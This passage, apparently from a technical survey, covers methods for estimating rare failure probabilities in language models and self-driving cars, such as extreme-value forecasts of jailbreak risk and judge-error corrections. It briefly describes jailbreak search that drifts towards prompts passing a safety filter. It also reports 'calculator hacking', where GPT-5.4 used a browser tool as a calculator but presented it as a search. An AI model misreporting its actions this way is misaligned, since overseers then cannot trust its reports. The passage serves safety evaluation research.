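Many of these failures are common enough to estimate without a special method. The GPT-OSS-20B test took 1,900 runs, and the same number of plain runs would have produced about 35 failures and a relative error of 17%. Subset simulation would have an error of around 12% if its samples were independent, but correlation within the chains would remove most of that advantage. Subset simulation clearly helped with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the test took 3,700 runs and the same number of plain runs would have produced about one failure.

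Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling in four cases, with five repeats of each. In every case, the method's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities. They warn that ties in the score can bias the estimate, for instance when several answers have the same length and the threshold equals that length.

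The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not use greedy decoding, so the same prompt could produce a short answer or a long one. Subset simulation can handle this if it stores each answer with its prompt and treats the pair as one sample. The estimate then accounts for randomness in both prompts and answers, whereas the estimates for the other models account only for randomness in prompts. The result for Claude also includes the effect of its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% by the fourth level, because the search had moved towards prompts that pass the filter.

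### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

All the methods described so far estimate a probability from samples that include the failure or, for Wu and Hilton's extrapolation, from the model's activations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure g(x) for a modest number of test prompts and forecast its highest value among many more prompts. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of record values such as the highest flood in a century.

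Their forecast works with a transformed probability, the risk score

ψ = −ln(−ln g(x)),

which rises with g(x). They assume that, for the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, set the share equal to 1/n:

−ln n = aψ + b

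ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Reversing the transformation gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for ψ(n) with the wrong sign in front of b, but the correct sign follows from the line before the formula.

For a simple example, fit the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a g(x) above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a g(x) above 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln g(x) are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the prompt ten times rarer multiplies −ln g(x) by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

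| Rarity of the prompt | −ln g(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |

No test prompt fails more than about once in 10,000 answers, yet the forecast for a million prompts includes one that fails 6.5% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the measured values. If the second measured value were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast failure rate would drop from 6.5% to 1.2%.

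Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, a probability the model can compute in a single pass. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to the risk scores ψ of all the test requests.

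They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n prompts once. This is 1 minus the product of 1 − g(x) over the n prompts, where g(x) is the chance that the model fails on prompt x. It can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

A specific sentence is just one of many harmful answers, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term. They estimated g(x) by sampling 100 to 500 answers per request. The forecasts were more accurate in this test, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were also right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

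The straight-line assumption can't account for a kind of failure absent from the test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in a rare language in which the model's safety training does not work. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of them. It would then miss that failure region, and the ten highest scores would come from quite different prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and their longest forecasts cover only about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test.

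Angell and colleagues combined their estimates of g(x) with a forecast that makes fewer assumptions. If a share F of the test prompts has a g(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a g(x) above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, it is 63% when F = 99% and n = 100. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which made prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests. Without an extrapolation formula, the method also can't estimate this chance for values of τ above the highest g(x) in the test.

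### What each method requires

| Method | Source of chance | Access to the model | Other requirements | Extent of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Internals and token probabilities | Example failures and a judge | Down to about 10⁻⁴, with noisy references |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | Internals and token probabilities | A search signal that covers the whole failure | Down to about 10⁻⁹, for harmless events |
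| Dorman and colleagues | Answers | Answers, including continuations of half-written ones | A graded score | Down to about 10⁻⁵ |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | Internals | A prompt distribution with a known formula | Down to 10⁻⁹, for single tokens |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts, and answers if decoding is random | Answers only | A graded score | Four cases |
| Jones and colleagues | Both | Token probabilities or many answers per prompt | Test prompts typical of use | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test |

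An outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use the methods with the deepest checks, because those need the model's internals. RARETRAP needs only the answers, but it works only for failures that come in degrees, such as length. To use it for a yes-or-no failure, such as an agent deleting a database, the tester would need a score that rises as the agent gets closer to doing so. Jones and colleagues' forecast works with yes-or-no failures, but estimating a g(x) of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% by plain sampling would take about a million answers per test prompt.

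A developer with full access can combine methods. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure g(x) with fewer samples, and using most of the samples on the riskiest prompts, since only the ten highest scores affect the forecast. If importance sampling misses a common way a dangerous prompt causes failures, then besides underestimating that prompt's risk, it could drop the prompt from the top ten and distort the forecast for all the others.

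## How much does the answer depend on the assumed disturbances?

Likelihood ratios correct for the tester's choice of q, but not for errors in p. The estimate converges on the failure probability under p, the nominal distribution the tester wrote down. If sensor errors in real use are larger than p assumes, or tend to occur together, the true failure probability is different, and more runs will not reveal the difference.

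### Small errors in p

In the system that fails when a single Gaussian disturbance X reaches 4, μ is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ if X has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 1.1, μ is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times as high. The difference in standard deviation is hard to notice in ordinary conditions, because the share of values between −2 and 2 falls only from 95% to 93%.

Suppose the tester estimated the standard deviation from 200 sensor readings. The estimate's standard error is then about 5%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.1. Over that interval, μ rises from 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 31. When the standard deviation is near 1, a 1% error in it changes μ by about 17%, so estimating μ to within 10% takes about 14,000 readings. A thousand runs from N(4,1) are enough to bring the simulation error down to that level.

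Even 14,000 readings are enough only if the disturbances are Gaussian. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, looks much like a Gaussian but has more extreme values. With this distribution, μ is 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, 19 times the Gaussian value. Two hundred readings would contain on average about 1.5 values beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian, and this difference is too small to tell the two distributions apart.

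Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study how estimates of the chance that a sum of many independent disturbances exceeds a high level are affected when the tester's data lack the most extreme values. If the disturbances have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly, the sum usually gets that high because of one enormous disturbance, so leaving out the tail removes almost all of the probability. With light tails, as in a Gaussian, many disturbances each contribute a little, and the missing tail matters much less.

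In the 100-step example, the system fails when the average disturbance is at least 0.5, and the disturbances have light tails. The largest of 10,000 logged readings is typically about 3.7, and excluding disturbances above that lowers μ by only about 5%. A small error in the mean matters more because it recurs at every step. If the true mean is 0.01 instead of zero, μ is two-thirds higher.

The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty from data, resamples the readings many times and records how much the answer varies. Resampling cannot produce a reading larger than the largest in the data, and Huang, Lam and Liu found that the bootstrap vastly understates the uncertainty for heavy-tailed disturbances, even when the number of readings approaches 1/μ.

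### Disturbances that occur together

At the eight-look crosswalk, each look misses the pedestrian with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and μ is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose that low sun dazzles the camera in 1% of approaches and each look then misses with probability 0.5. In the other 99%, each look misses with probability 0.096, so the overall miss rate is still 0.1. The crash probability becomes

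0.01 × 9/256 + 0.99 × 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about 480 times as high. Almost all the crashes happen in low sun. Yet the correlation between any two looks is only 0.018, which a tester could easily dismiss as negligible.

Dependence can also make failures rarer. If a system fails when two standard Gaussian disturbances add up to at least 6, μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ when they are independent. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, and a correlation of −0.2 lowers it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

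### Trying several versions of p on the same runs

The tester can examine other assumptions without running the system again. For an alternative nominal distribution p′, the estimate is

μ̂′ = (1/n) × Σ 1_F(xᵢ) p′(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

The runs, their outcomes and q stay the same, and only the numerator changes. The table applies this to 1,000 runs from N(4,1).

| Assumed distribution of X | μ | Relative error from the same 1,000 runs |
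|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.9 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7% |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0% |

The failure probability for this system should therefore be reported as a range, from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The 7% margin around 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ covers only the sampling error.

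The range depends on which alternatives the tester considers. The tester could instead allow every distribution within a set KL divergence of p. Raising the standard deviation to 1.1 gives a divergence of 0.0097. The worst distribution at that divergence shifts as much probability as possible onto the failures, which raises μ to 0.0028, 88 times the original value. Such a bound is safe but often too wide to be useful. Huang, Lam and Liu mention earlier work in which the bound becomes much worse if the alternatives may also change how the disturbances depend on one another.

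Reweighting is unreliable when p′ gives substantial probability to failures that q rarely sampled. Suppose the system also fails when X is −6 or lower. Under p, that region contributes 0.003% of μ, so leaving it out has a negligible effect. If a miscalibrated sensor shifts the mean of X to −1.5, the left-hand region has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the right-hand one only 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Reweighting the runs from N(4,1) gives the second number, which is 180 times too low, even though the calculated relative error is about 8%.

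Long runs cause a different problem, because small changes to many disturbances compound. Suppose a tester drew most of the 600 random numbers in a crosswalk run from p and wants the answer for slightly larger disturbances. Raising all 600 standard deviations by 1% multiplies the average squared weight by 1.13, but raising them by 5% multiplies it by 24, and by 10%, about 750,000. The tester can then reweight for a change in a few important disturbances, but needs new runs for a change in all of them.

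It helps to choose the alternatives before testing. A defensive mixture that includes p caps the weights only under p, but if the proposal also draws a share α of its runs from each alternative, no weight exceeds 1/α under any of them. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) uses importance sampling to estimate how much each of several correlated inputs contributes to failure, which can suggest where better data would be most valuable.

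### When the judge is wrong

The failure label can be wrong too. If a judge flags a true failure with probability TPR and a safe run with probability FPR, then

judged probability = TPR × μ + FPR × (1 − μ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If μ is 10⁻⁵ and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000, the judged probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the true value. Missed failures matter far less here. A judge that misses a fifth of them but raises no false alarms gives 8 × 10⁻⁶. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a safety target. With the first judge, showing that μ is below 10⁻⁵ requires showing that the judged probability is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

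Solving for μ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

μ = (judged probability − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The tester has to know FPR very precisely to use the correction. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula, estimating a μ of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% would take about 100 million human-labeled safe answers, even if the judged rate had no error. Labeling 10 million plain runs by hand would be just as accurate. The correction is therefore practical only for common failures.

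Skewed sampling changes which of these mistakes appear. In a test of 1,000 runs drawn from N(4,1), about 500 are safe. If the judge raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 safe runs, 95% of such tests contain no false alarms, so the estimate stays near the true μ and does not reveal the judge's fault. But a single false alarm at X = 2, where the weight is 1, adds 0.001 to the estimate, about 30 times μ.

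A search can also select for false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge flagged as harmful, mostly after attacks on language models. By its counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%), though the paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their harm probabilities, but on requests without jailbreaks, where its accuracy may differ.

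One attack in the audit tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer most likely to be harmful, so it accumulates false alarms. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* then multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful, and this attack's rate became the lowest. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the same wrong label.

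With importance sampling, people can check every flagged run, because only flagged runs contribute to the estimate and 1,000 runs from N(4,1) produce about 500 of them. This removes the false alarms if the people are right. It doesn't recover failures that the judge missed, and if the judge misses a whole kind of failure, the estimate omits it, just as it omits a missed failure region.

### Where p comes from

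Testers take p from recordings, expert judgement or logs of actual use. Traffic recordings, such as those used to build O'Kelly and colleagues' driver model, cover ordinary driving well but contain few of the extreme manoeuvres that μ depends on. Experts can estimate how often those manoeuvres occur, but nobody has enough experience to check an estimate of once in a million drives.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists how to estimate remaining risk as an open question in testing cars on selected high-risk scenes. Part of the difficulty is knowing how often each scene occurs. Suppose a car crashes once in every 10,000 times another vehicle cuts in sharply. If that happens every 100 kilometres, the car crashes once per million kilometres, but if it happens every 1,000 kilometres, the car crashes once per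 ten million.

For language models, p has to cover how users word their requests. The worst rewording of one request to Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm probability of 0.28. If one user in 1,000 chose that wording and the rest chose the much safer original, the average harm probability would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. That average depends almost entirely on the one-in-1,000 figure, which is a guess. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts as a next step.

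### Usage logs as p

A company with a deployed model can take its test prompts from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then counts how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur. After release, the same grader is applied to real traffic, so the forecast rates can be compared with those in deployment.

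OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. For GPT-5.4, the forecast beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption for 8 of them.

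The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, which removes the error from using old prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this case, relying on old prompts caused less error than the test environment did. That may not hold for a product with new abilities, which users would approach differently.

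Three limits apply to these figures:

- The sample excludes business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who do not share their data. Williams and colleagues call their forecasts "estimates conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".
- The forecast and the check use the same grader, so close agreement between them says nothing about the grader's accuracy.
- OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a million.

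For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and correcting for the skew afterwards. A log provides samples from p but no formula for p(x). The tester can still pick logged conversations with unequal, known probabilities and weight them accordingly, but the estimate leaves out all prompts outside the log.

Outsiders have no access to such logs. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare.

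### Simulators and real roads

Driving simulators have the same weakness as OpenAI's test environment. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a simulator (*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*). They also tried mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. The table shows the tests in which simulation and reality gave different results.

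| Driving system and track | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based neural network, harder track | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based system, harder track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the lidar-based system the exact positions of the obstacles, it never failed in either setting. Its real failures therefore came from perception errors that the simulator did not reproduce.

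*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track with a full-size car. Two tests that had failed in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in five of eight real runs, including one collision. In another test, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the nearest hazard, but the real one came within 1.94 metres.

These experiments involve a handful of runs and failure rates of tens of per cent, so they can't show how accurate a simulated probability of 10⁻⁶ is. A small omission from the simulator could cause an error larger than the estimate itself. If one real drive in 10,000 includes a lighting condition that the simulator lacks, and the car crashes in a tenth of those drives, those crashes add 10⁻⁵ to μ, ten times the simulated probability. Reweighting cannot recover the missing probability because no simulated run contains the condition.

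Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They warn that making a simulator more realistic in one respect does not show that its test results match real ones.

### Is a probability under a disputed p worth reporting?

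The case against reporting a probability is that readers will take it for a real failure rate. Huang, Lam and Liu write that errors in the input model can make a rare-event estimate "erroneous or even meaningless". A small margin of error makes the estimate more misleading, because it accounts only for sampling error, not errors in the input model. An engineer might do better to report the failures without a probability.

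The case for reporting a failure probability is that readers can criticize the stated disturbance distribution, p. An attack success rate also depends on the choice of test cases, but nobody has presented that choice as a distribution. A fixed p also lets testers compare systems under the same conditions, and Eshra and colleagues use the probabilities from their artificial prompts for such comparisons. OpenAI's forecasts can also be proved wrong by real traffic.

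The ranking of two systems can also depend on p, which weakens the argument from comparison. In Eshra and colleagues' results, Nemotron-Nano-9B gave extremely long answers about a tenth as often as Mistral-7B under one prompt distribution and 29 times as often under another. A ranking deserves trust only if it holds under every version of p that people seriously propose. Testers can make that check possible by publishing each run with its outcome and its density under q, so that anyone who disputes p can recalculate the result under a different p.
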